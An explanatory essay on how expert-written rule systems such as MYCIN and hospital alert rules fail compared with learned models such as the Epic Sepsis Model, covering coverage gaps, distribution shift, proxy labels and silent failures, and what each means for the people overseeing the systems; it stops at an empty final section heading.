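# How expert-built and learned advice systems fail, and what that means for oversight

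## Two ways to build a system that gives advice

An advice system is a computer program that takes the facts of a case and returns a recommendation, such as a drug for an infection or a warning that a patient is getting worse. A person normally makes the decision and may overrule the program. In an *expert-built system*, the advice follows from rules or weights that people wrote down. In a *learned system*, a fitting procedure adjusts the program until its output agrees with recorded examples or earns a high reward. Both kinds can do the same job, and a user may not know which kind they are using. But they tend to fail in different ways, which matters to whoever has to catch the failures.

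Both approaches are old. Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a program that learned from examples to sort things into two classes, in 1957. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that helped chemists identify molecules, dates from the mid-1960s. Stanford researchers later built MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. Their account, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general problem-solving methods. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, AI researchers turned to symbolic techniques in the 1970s while work on learning from data continued in Soviet and engineering journals, and the statistical tools regained a foothold only in the 1980s. Deep learning, which fits large neural networks to data, has since taken over much of the computer analysis of images and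 text.

### Writing the knowledge down

An expert system has two main parts. The *knowledge base* stores facts and rules about a subject, and the *inference engine* applies them to the case at hand. A typical rule has the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". Suppose the rules are simply "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Given A, the engine can work forwards to B and then to C. It can also work backwards. To settle whether C is true, it finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and prompts the user to say whether A is true. Either way, a specialist can review the sequence of rules the engine used and object to a particular step.

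Getting the rules is the slow part. A *knowledge engineer*, who knows far more about the program than about the subject, interviews a specialist and turns the answers into rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the same Stanford work, describes the routine. The specialist proposes a new rule or a change, and the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to check that they still work. If any fail, the two discuss the problem and start again. Otherwise, the specialist tries new cases. If one goes wrong, they also start again. They stop when a substantial number of cases run without trouble.

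Some specialists wanted to see similar rules before adding a new one, mainly to judge how strongly a new piece of evidence should count, and an expert sometimes had to understand how the engine would use a rule. The group had assumed that specialists would need neither. Communication is also a problem, because the vocabulary an expert uses to explain the subject to a novice is probably not good enough for solving hard cases.

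The stopping point matters more for safety. Even after a run of successful cases, a system may still have a *coverage gap*, a situation for which it has no suitable rule. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described programs of this type as relying mostly on canned tactics rather than first principles, so when the rules run out, the programs usually have no underlying theory to reason from. Software can find some gaps in advance. The Stanford group wrote a checker that compares rules and reports contradictions, redundancy and incompleteness, but it presumably cannot report a disease that nobody thought to mention. When a case falls in a gap, the system may give no answer, which is called *abstention*. A worse design falls back on a default without telling the user.

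### Fitting a program to examples

Some tasks are too hard to code by hand but easy to illustrate, and this is where *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, begins its account of learning. Each training example is a pair: a description $x_i$ of the case (the pixels of a chest scan, for instance) and a *label* $y_i$, the answer attached to it (perhaps "sick"). The model is a formula $f(x, w)$ whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers $w$, the parameters. A *loss function* $\ell$ turns each answer into a penalty, which is small when the answer is close to the label. For $n$ examples the average training loss is

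$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(y_i, f(x_i, w)\bigr)$$

Training means looking for the $w$ that makes $L$ small. The usual method is to calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that gets 4 of 50 training cases wrong has a loss of 0.08. But a tiny change to a parameter rarely changes an answer, so this loss usually stays the same and doesn't show which direction to step. Engineers therefore use a smoother penalty. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats supervised deep learning as the same minimisation, with neural networks as $f$.

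The formula measures loss against the labels, but the records often lack the thing that matters, such as how ill a patient is. The builders then use a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as the cost of the patient's care. A model can have a tiny loss on cost and still be a poor guide to illness.

Even with good labels, a low $L$ does not guarantee a low loss on different cases. The textbook's extreme example is a look-up table that stores every training case with its label and returns one fixed answer for anything else. It has the lowest possible training loss but is useless. The builders want a low average loss over future cases, which nobody can compute. The standard remedy is to keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those.

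Testing on held-back examples exposes the look-up table, but it doesn't protect against a change of setting, because those examples come from the same collection as the rest. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* works through a proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that the perceptron will do well on new cases if it has enough examples and a flat boundary can separate the two classes. The proof swaps a new case with a training case and argues that, on average, the swap makes no difference. This argument is valid only if both cases come from the same source.

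A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it now handles. The proof does not apply under such a shift. Photographs of cars in Italy may be good training data for a system used in Rome or Milan but bad for one used in Tokyo. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes shifts in hospitals that come from different patient groups, different protocols, or equipment from another manufacturer. Models trained on images from particular MRI scanners have lost accuracy on images from other machines.

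### One mark, two hospitals

A shift can do a lot of damage when the model relies on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and corner, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures of the same kind cannot show whether a network is using shape, location or pixel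 count.

In an invented example, hospital A has a scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of some images. Because of how the wards use the scanner, the mark appears on 90% of sick patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients' scans. A model trained there learns to classify patients with marked scans as sick and the rest as healthy. It is right about 90% of each group, and a test on held-back scans from hospital A confirms that accuracy. In hospital B, the mark appears on half of each group's scans, so the same model is right only half the time.

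The other system is a rule that a specialist wrote based on symptoms and blood tests. It gives an answer in 80% of cases at either hospital, and 85% of those answers are right. It is therefore right in 68% of all cases (0.80 × 0.85), wrong in 12%, and gives no answer in 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the mark, hospital A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
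| Model that follows the mark, hospital B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Expert rule, either hospital | 68 | 12 | 20 |

On the evidence available at hospital A, the model is the better choice. At hospital B, it fails without giving the user any sign that something is wrong, which is called a *silent failure*. It still gives an answer for every patient, and the screen looks the same. The expert rule also fails silently for 12 patients in 100. For another 20, it gives no advice, but the doctor knows that the advice is missing.

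The rule's figures hold steady only because the example assumes that symptoms and blood tests relate to the disease in the same way in both hospitals, that staff record them in the same way, and that the mix of patients is the same. If hospital B treated much younger patients, both the 85% and the 80% could drop. Having a person write the rule doesn't by itself make it reliable at a new hospital. A radiologist at hospital A might have noticed the mark and written a rule about it, and that rule would have failed at hospital B just as the model did. A model trained on the symptoms and blood tests might have performed as consistently across the two hospitals as the specialist's rule.

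### Measuring more than accuracy

A model can have high accuracy and still be wrong about half the patients it flags. Suppose hospital A scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and the mark appears on 90 of the sick and 90 of the 900 healthy. A model that flags every patient with the mark is right about 900 of the 1,000, so its accuracy is 90%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it flags, is also 90% (90 of 100). But its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is 50% (90 of 180). A program that labelled every patient healthy would also reach 90% accuracy, with a sensitivity of zero.

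Positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were sick, the mark would appear on 450 sick and 50 healthy patients, and the value would rise to 90% with no change in the model. In hospital B, where 100 of the 1,000 patients are sick, the mark appears on 50 sick and 450 healthy patients, so the value is 10%. This equals the share of all patients who are sick, so the mark gives no information about who is sick.

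Many systems return a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often report their *area under the curve* (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients the system wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. If three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't help decide where to set the threshold or predict how many alarms will be false.

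### Who wrote it, and who can read it

Whether a person can understand a system's behaviour is a separate question from whether experts wrote that behaviour or the system learned it.

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, used a program to build a list of if-then rules from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart condition for which doctors routinely estimate stroke risk. The program could choose among more than 4,000 drugs and conditions, plus age and gender, and it produced a list of seven lines. The first line puts the risk of stroke within a year at 58.9% for patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body. The last two lines cover patients who match no earlier line, and put the risk at 4.6% for those aged 70 or under and 8.7% for those over 70.

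A doctor could memorise the list. The method's average AUC was 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS2, a hand-designed points score that doctors already use. The records were insurance claims, so the list predicts recorded strokes, a mild case of a proxy label. As Letham and colleagues observe, such lists have the same form as the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Combining a large number of these lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but made the result too complex for a person to read.

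Hand-written rules can also become unreadable. XCON was a rule-based program that configured computer systems. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that over seven years it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder and harder to change. Anyone with the right training could presumably read a single rule, but it is much harder to predict what 6,200 rules will do together. Even a small rule base can be hard to understand. Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that the choice and order of the conditions inside a rule reflect design decisions that the rule doesn't state, and that people are better able to understand and modify the system when those decisions are spelled out.

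| | A person can read it | A person can hardly read it as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the behaviour | CHADS2 points score | XCON's 6,200 rules |
| A procedure fitted the behaviour to data or reward | The seven-line stroke list of Letham and colleagues | Large neural networks; many rule lists combined |

A system that learns from experts' examples belongs in the bottom row because the experts supplied only answers. Each label is the treatment a specialist chose, and training lowers the loss by matching that choice, whatever the reasons for it were. The model may match it by using information the specialist ignored. *Knowledge Engineering* already mentions learning from hospital records as a way to automate much of the interviewing.

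Learning from reward belongs in the bottom row too. The system tries actions, receives a number for how well things turned out rather than a label for each case, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. People write the reward, but it defines only what counts as success, not how the system should behave. Whether people can read the result depends on the form of the model, and they usually can't read a deep neural network. Distribution shift also affects these systems. The National Academies describe a system trained by reward that beat the Swiss champion in a drone race by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it on a slightly different track.

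## MYCIN: treatment advice from rules written by specialists

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. The Stanford group wrote its rules with the help of infectious-disease specialists. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three programs that share these rules. One runs consultations, one explains them, and one lets a specialist add rules. Because the programs use the same rules, a user who distrusts a piece of advice can trace much of it to particular rules.

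### One consultation

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* follows the case of a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated without the program's help. He had neurological symptoms. The laboratory had seen no organism in his spinal fluid under a microscope, and a culture was still pending. The consultation took 43 numbered prompts, and the order of most of them depended on the rules.

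In a consultation, MYCIN tries to apply a single rule, RULE092, which Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* calls the goal rule. The rule applies if at least one organism requires treatment and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has shown. The program then lists the drugs likely to work and picks the best. Otherwise, it tells the user that the patient needs no treatment.

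The engine works backwards from there. To test the first condition, it looks for rules that conclude that an organism requires treatment, and finds RULE090, which covers organisms associated with significant disease. It then has to determine whether the organism is significant. Several rules address that, including RULE038, which concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule determines where a sample came from, so the engine asks the user. Under this method, called backward chaining, the engine asks every question after the routine opening ones because a rule requires the answer.

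For a laboratory result, such as the identity of an organism, the engine asks the user first and turns to the rules only if the user doesn't know. For a matter of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries the rules before asking the user. It tries every rule relevant to a point, because most rules supply only partial evidence. If a condition of a rule fails or cannot be established, for example because the user typed UNKNOWN, the engine drops the rule and skips the questions that the remaining conditions would have raised.

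In the typescript, the program first prompted for the patient's name, age, sex and race. At least one rule treated race as evidence about the infection. The program then used the answers about symptoms to link the spinal fluid culture with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. At question 35 it prompted the user to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY.

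The program displayed RULE545. Five of its conditions already held: the patient had meningitis, the smear showed no organism, the infection was bacterial, he had no history of neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* (strength 0.75) and *Klebsiella* (0.5). The user asked how the program had established that the infection was bacterial by typing HOW and the number of that condition. The program listed seven rules with the evidence from each. Satisfied, the user answered yes to question 35.

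A few prompts later, the user had to enter whether the patient had serious burns, because RULE578 treats burns as evidence for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Typing WHY twice took the user up through that rule to RULE092, the original goal. The user again answered yes, and the program then listed four bacteria to treat: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. It marked all four as inferred from clinical evidence only, because the laboratory had found none of them.

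MYCIN then chose the drugs, using a table for each organism that showed how likely each drug was to work against it. For *Pseudomonas*, colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin were all rated 0.96, and carbenicillin 0.65. The program treated drugs within 0.05 of each other as equal and broke the tie with the specialists' ranking of overall effectiveness, which put gentamicin first. It then checked for reasons not to use a drug, such as an allergy, and looked for a combination that covered every organism with as few drugs as possible. For this patient it recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from his weight of 70 kg. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it replaced it with penicillin and rated the two plans as equivalent.

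The figures in the tables came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, and Shortliffe noted that another hospital could substitute its own. A hospital that forgot would have received advice based on Stanford's bacteria. This is a distribution shift, even though the system never learned from examples. The early version of MYCIN chose among drugs with ordinary program code instead of rules. It couldn't explain that choice well because its explanations worked by retrieving rules. The group later rewrote the procedure to fix this.

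### Certainty factors

Most medical rules are only partly reliable, so each MYCIN conclusion carried a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to +1. A factor of +1 meant the conclusion was definitely true, −1 meant it was definitely false, and 0 meant either that there was no evidence or that the evidence for and against it balanced. Users could also indicate how certain they were of their own answers by typing a whole number up to 10 after them. Shortliffe preferred whole numbers partly because they discouraged people from reading the factors as probabilities.

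RULE037 has four conditions. If an organism's identity is not known with certainty, and the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the identity is uncertain, and the other three conditions have certainties of 1 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for aerobic growth. The identity condition is either true or false, so here it counts as 1.

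The premise as a whole takes the lowest of these values, 0.6. The engine multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

Now suppose that a different rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. Two positive values $a$ and $b$ combine as

$$a + b(1-a) = 0.48 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.48) = 0.74$$

The new evidence closes half the gap between 0.48 and full certainty. The order of the two rules doesn't matter, and more positive evidence can never push the total above 1.

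The same arithmetic appears to explain why the program in the consultation above recorded *E. coli* at 0.74, although RULE545 supports it at 0.75. The program had concluded that the infection was bacterial with a certainty of 0.98, and 0.98 × 0.75 is 0.735, or 0.74 rounded.

This scheme has some oddities. A condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less counts as false, so RULE037 would contribute nothing if the certainty of aerobic growth were 0.2, but about 0.17 if it were 0.21. The formula also ignores overlap between rules. If two specialists put the same fact into differently worded rules, each worth 0.5, the program would reach a certainty of 0.75 from one piece of evidence.

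The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors seem to have mattered little. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on how the group tested MYCIN, Clancey and Cooper varied the factors over a wide range and the program's decisions hardly changed. The group concluded that the content of the rules mattered more. Someone reviewing such a system for dangerous faults should therefore probably look for wrong or missing rules rather than debate whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

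### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The group's early evaluations were hard to interpret. In two studies of bacteremia, a bloodstream infection, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved of about 75% of it. The developers had hoped for majority approval in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But they did not know how a human specialist would have scored, and the reviewers knew they were judging a computer. One reviewer objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

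The next study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, removed both problems. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. The researchers entered written summaries of the cases into MYCIN and gave the same summaries to five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received was a tenth set of prescriptions.

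Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority of the evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
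|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

A majority here means five or more of the eight evaluators. MYCIN's 52 ratings come to 65%, compared with a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable organism, but the doctors tended to achieve this by giving several broad drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

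MYCIN's treatment advice did not get majority approval from the evaluators in three cases. In all three, it had prescribed penicillin where many of the evaluators wanted a combination of drugs. That looks like a pattern, though three cases are too few to be sure.

Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A statistical test ruled out the idea that all ten prescribers were equally good, but much of the spread comes from the lowest-scoring prescribers. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty specialist was two ratings out of 80. The patients came from Stanford, though the judges didn't, so the study can't show how the program would have done with another region's infections. MYCIN also worked from tidy written summaries, whereas a doctor typing in facts at the bedside might have left some out or got them wrong.

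The evaluators often disagreed with each other. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings and found that two evaluators differed about 4 times in 10 on whether a prescription was acceptable. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, there was no two-thirds majority either way. He also found that 37 of the 800 ratings were inconsistent, such as an evaluator rejecting a treatment identical to their own recommendation. When he scored the evaluators' own prescriptions by their colleagues' ratings, half of the evaluators scored higher than all the original prescribers, including MYCIN.

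The study supports only the claim that, on hard cases, other specialists found MYCIN's advice about as acceptable as that of Stanford's specialists. The group had chosen not to judge MYCIN by patients' outcomes, because patients can die despite the right drug or recover despite the wrong one. Instead, it defined MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong.

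### The India ink case

Yu and colleagues attribute part of MYCIN's success to its thoroughness. Once someone has added information about a rare disease, the program will always check for it, whereas a doctor may forget it. A session from 29 November 1977 shows what could happen when nobody had added the necessary information.

The patient was a 73-year-old woman taking prednisone, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She had been admitted to hospital with gut bleeding and grew steadily less alert. Laboratory staff examined her spinal fluid with India ink, which makes certain yeasts visible, and saw budding, yeast-like cells. The final diagnosis was meningitis caused by the fungus *Cryptococcus*.

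MYCIN ran the case from stored answers. Its summary of the facts included the India ink stain and the patient's weakened immune system. It then reported evidence for a virus, citing RULE564, and recommended supportive therapy but no antifungal drug.

The advice did contain some caution. The program marked the virus as inferred from clinical evidence only, and called for another spinal fluid sample within 8 to 24 hours, with a fungal culture among the tests. A doctor who followed this advice might have found the fungus eventually. But the output included no warning that the stain had shown an organism the program couldn't identify.

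The program then prompted the user to say whether the result was correct. The user typed NO, and the program reported for the first time that it had been unable to reach any conclusion about the organism's identity. It could evidently detect the problem, so the developers could have made it print that line with the original advice, where users would have seen it without first having to reject the result.

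The user replied that the program should have identified *Cryptococcus*, and chose to let it guide the search for the fault. It found one relevant rule, RULE378, which mentions *Cryptococcus* but requires a different stain, the acid-fast stain used for tuberculosis. It displayed the rule and showed that the stain condition was false for this patient. The user confirmed that the rule was correct and should not have applied here, so the fault had to be a missing rule.

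The user typed in a new rule, which became RULE260. Under this rule, if the infection is meningitis and the stain is India ink, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Cryptococcus*. The program translated the rule back into English for approval and prompted the user for the kinds of organism it should cover, the user's surname (Bennett) and a reason for the change. It then began running the case again, less than nine minutes after the first run. *Cryptococcus* was now the most likely cause, and the program recommended flucytosine and amphotericin B, the two antifungal drugs that the patient's doctors had already started.

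Each rule had a name and a list of conditions, and the program recorded which conditions had failed. It could show the user the only rule that had come close to applying and exactly why it hadn't applied. The program also stored the answers for that patient, so it could test the repaired rule on the same facts.

But the search started only because the user already knew the diagnosis. A doctor who consulted MYCIN because they were unsure about the stain would have had no reason to type NO. The session also appears among demonstrations of the program's features, so the developers may have chosen or prepared the case to demonstrate the debugging tool. The session is better evidence of how a repair worked than of how often rules were missing.

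One successful rerun doesn't show that a new rule is safe. *The Problem of Evaluation* warns that new rules can interact unexpectedly with old ones and spoil cases the program used to handle well. The group's routine included rerunning old cases for this reason, but the India ink session shows a rerun of only one.

### Infections and facts outside the rules

Some gaps were known in advance. In another session, a user asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia. The program displayed a message saying that it covered only bacteremia, meningitis and cystitis (a bladder infection), and that because its knowledge base was incomplete, it would treat every other infection like bacteremia. It then listed drugs, with penicillin and ampicillin as first choices, and a 28-day course.

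Treating an unfamiliar infection like a familiar one is a risky default, but here the user could at least see that MYCIN was doing so and discount the advice. The developers could write that notice because they knew which infections they had left out. They presumably didn't know that the rule about India ink was missing, or they would have written it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a deeper gap in MYCIN's rules. He wrote that if a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. Cholera kills through fluid loss, and MYCIN's rules linked organisms to drugs. They didn't represent what happens to the patient during treatment, or the need to keep the patient alive until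 the drug works.

McCarthy allowed that this might not matter much in practice, because a doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. McCarthy also suggested that worries about doctors being misled might partly reflect programmers' low opinion of their users. On this view, MYCIN's safety depends on the doctor understanding the program's limits.

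A rule about fluids for cholera would be easy to add, but the next example would need another rule. McCarthy mentioned that a more advanced MYCIN might have to know that patients won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless they are convinced they need it. No specialist in infections would think to write that rule, because everyone involved already knows it.

Even a correct rule could leave out the knowledge that justified it. Tetracycline can harm developing bones and teeth, so one MYCIN rule advised against it for young patients, but the rule contained only the drug, the age and the conclusion. A doctor who knows the reason can weigh the harm to a child's teeth against a life-threatening infection, while the program had only a certainty factor to work with.

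### Getting the rules and keeping them current

AI researchers call the difficulty of turning a specialist's knowledge into rules the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. The interviews and repeated tests are slow, and experts leave things out without noticing. *Interaction with Expert*, from the University of Texas's computer science department, observes that experts can't tell all they know but are quick to spot an error. Its example is a 17-year-old with a persistent fever, headache and heart symptoms. A program suggested lung cancer, with a certainty of 0.81, as well as the correct diagnosis, endocarditis, an infection of the heart lining.

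The specialist agreed that the symptoms were consistent with lung cancer, but no doctor would expect lung cancer in a patient so young. This was too obvious to mention until the program got it wrong. The developers then added rules to exclude certain cancers in young people. Similarly, the Stanford group often ran a new case and found that the program lacked some item that nobody had thought it would need.

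The quality of the rules therefore depends on the cases that come up, because experts can only react to the mistakes they see. If no test case had involved a teenager with a fever, the rules would still have allowed the program to diagnose lung cancer in such a patient.

Sometimes an expert's reasoning doesn't fit the rule format. One of MYCIN's specialists explained that he would ask about a particular skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, but that finding the lesion would then make him more confident. Written as a rule, this uses the organism's identity as evidence for itself, so an engine that works backwards would loop. The group had the engine try such rules only after all the others. This follows the specialist's intention, but a person reading the rule would also need to know about the delay to predict what the program will do.

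Developers have to keep changing the rules even after the system performs well. About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, so its developers had to make about 3,100 changes a year, or roughly 60 a week. Even if each change took only an hour to write and test, this would be more than a full-time job for one person, and any change could make the program mishandle an order it had previously handled correctly.

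## Hospital alert rules and a learned sepsis score as conditions change

Hospitals run many short rules inside their electronic patient records. Each rule checks a patient's record and displays an alert, such as a reminder to order a test, if its conditions hold. A rule can stop working even if nobody edits it, because it depends on things other people control, such as the hospital's drug codes. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own record system, so the researchers could inspect all of it, including the source code.

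### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms, but it often causes an underactive thyroid. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so it wrote a rule that alerted a patient's doctor if the patient had been taking amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients who were already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their doctors still saw the alert. Patients who started later had code 7099, so they could not meet the rule's first condition, however long they took the drug.

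For the first year, the change had no visible effect, because a new patient would not have triggered the alert that early. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new one. In February 2013, more than three years after the change, one of the researchers was demonstrating the record system and happened to choose this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

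Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were lost by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the malfunction, adjusting for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, but only 23,519 appeared, so about 29% were missing. The number of patients affected is probably smaller than the number of missing alerts, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

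This rule failed silently. Any doctor could have read it, but that would not have helped much because its medical advice was correct. To find the fault, a reader would have had to check the number 40 against the current drug list.

### Three more malfunctions

After the amiodarone case, the researchers plotted daily counts for all 201 active alerts. They found that an alert recommending a blood lead test for two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued. Old backup tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without filling in which values to accept. The software treated these empty conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. The researchers estimated that 176,708 alerts were not issued over 850 days.

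The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. The engineers' change log recorded neither that edit nor the later one that removed the conditions. The system also kept an automatic log, but a software fault made it useless for reconstructing the sequence. The faulty rule was easy to understand once the researchers had the tapes, but finding out which version the hospital had been running took much longer.

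The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users noticed quickly. During a software upgrade, programmers tidied the code that processed reminders without intending to change what it did. The system then displayed about 1.24 million alerts, including a mammogram reminder for a healthy two-month-old boy. The trend had predicted about 381,000 alerts.

In the last case, a server restart led to a fault in a separate service that sorted drugs into classes. The service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a class that includes aspirin. An alert recommending an antiplatelet for patients with coronary artery disease then appeared even for patients already taking one. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams needed weeks to trace and fix the fault.

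Doctors can complain more easily about an alert that makes no sense than about a missing one, because they would notice a missing alert only if they already knew it should have appeared.

### How often rules malfunction, and why

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for the clinical software at their organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw one or more a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, and the same number blamed changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of them, but only nine had found any through system testing. The researchers recruited through a professional mailing list, so people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. But hospitals that rely on user complaints presumably miss many cases where an alert silently stops appearing.

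A larger collection followed in 2018. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, gathered 68 cases from 14 US sites and classified each by its cause, how people discovered it, whether it was there from the start, and what it did to the alerts. The most common causes were:

- **Build errors.** The design was right, but someone entered it wrongly, for example by typing the wrong age limit.
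- **Conceptualisation errors.** The design itself left something out, such as a group of patients who should not trigger the alert.
- **New codes.** A drug, test or other item got a new code, and nobody updated the rule.

Software defects were also common, as were faults introduced when staff copied rules from a test system to the live one. In one case much like the amiodarone failure, a hospital added a new brand of the drug carbamazepine to its drug list but not to the rule that reminded doctors to check the drug's level in patients' blood. A new laboratory code for a test can also cause too many alerts, because the reminder to order the test may keep appearing after the doctor has ordered it.

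Conceptualisation errors resemble coverage gaps such as MYCIN's missing India ink rule. In the other two classes, the system can fail even when the specialist's knowledge is complete and correct, so interviewing experts more carefully would not prevent those failures.

Most of the 68 cases came from people's memories, so the collection can't show how often each type of malfunction occurs. The team also examined daily alert counts from five record systems and found several malfunctions the hospitals hadn't known about. At one site, it found more malfunctions by reading the comments doctors typed when they overrode an alert.

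### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a learned model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The model does not recommend treatments, unlike a sepsis policy that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning.

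Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, put the number of inputs at more than 40, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, long-term illnesses and drug orders. The first version used logistic regression, which combines the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \cdots + b_kx_k)}}$$

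Training sets the weights $b$, and a penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Much of the trouble began with the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. These labels are imperfect proxies because hospitals bill in different ways and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis or recognise it late. A model that matched them perfectly would predict when doctors notice sepsis, but doctors need warning of sepsis they have not yet noticed.

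### The 2021 validation at Michigan

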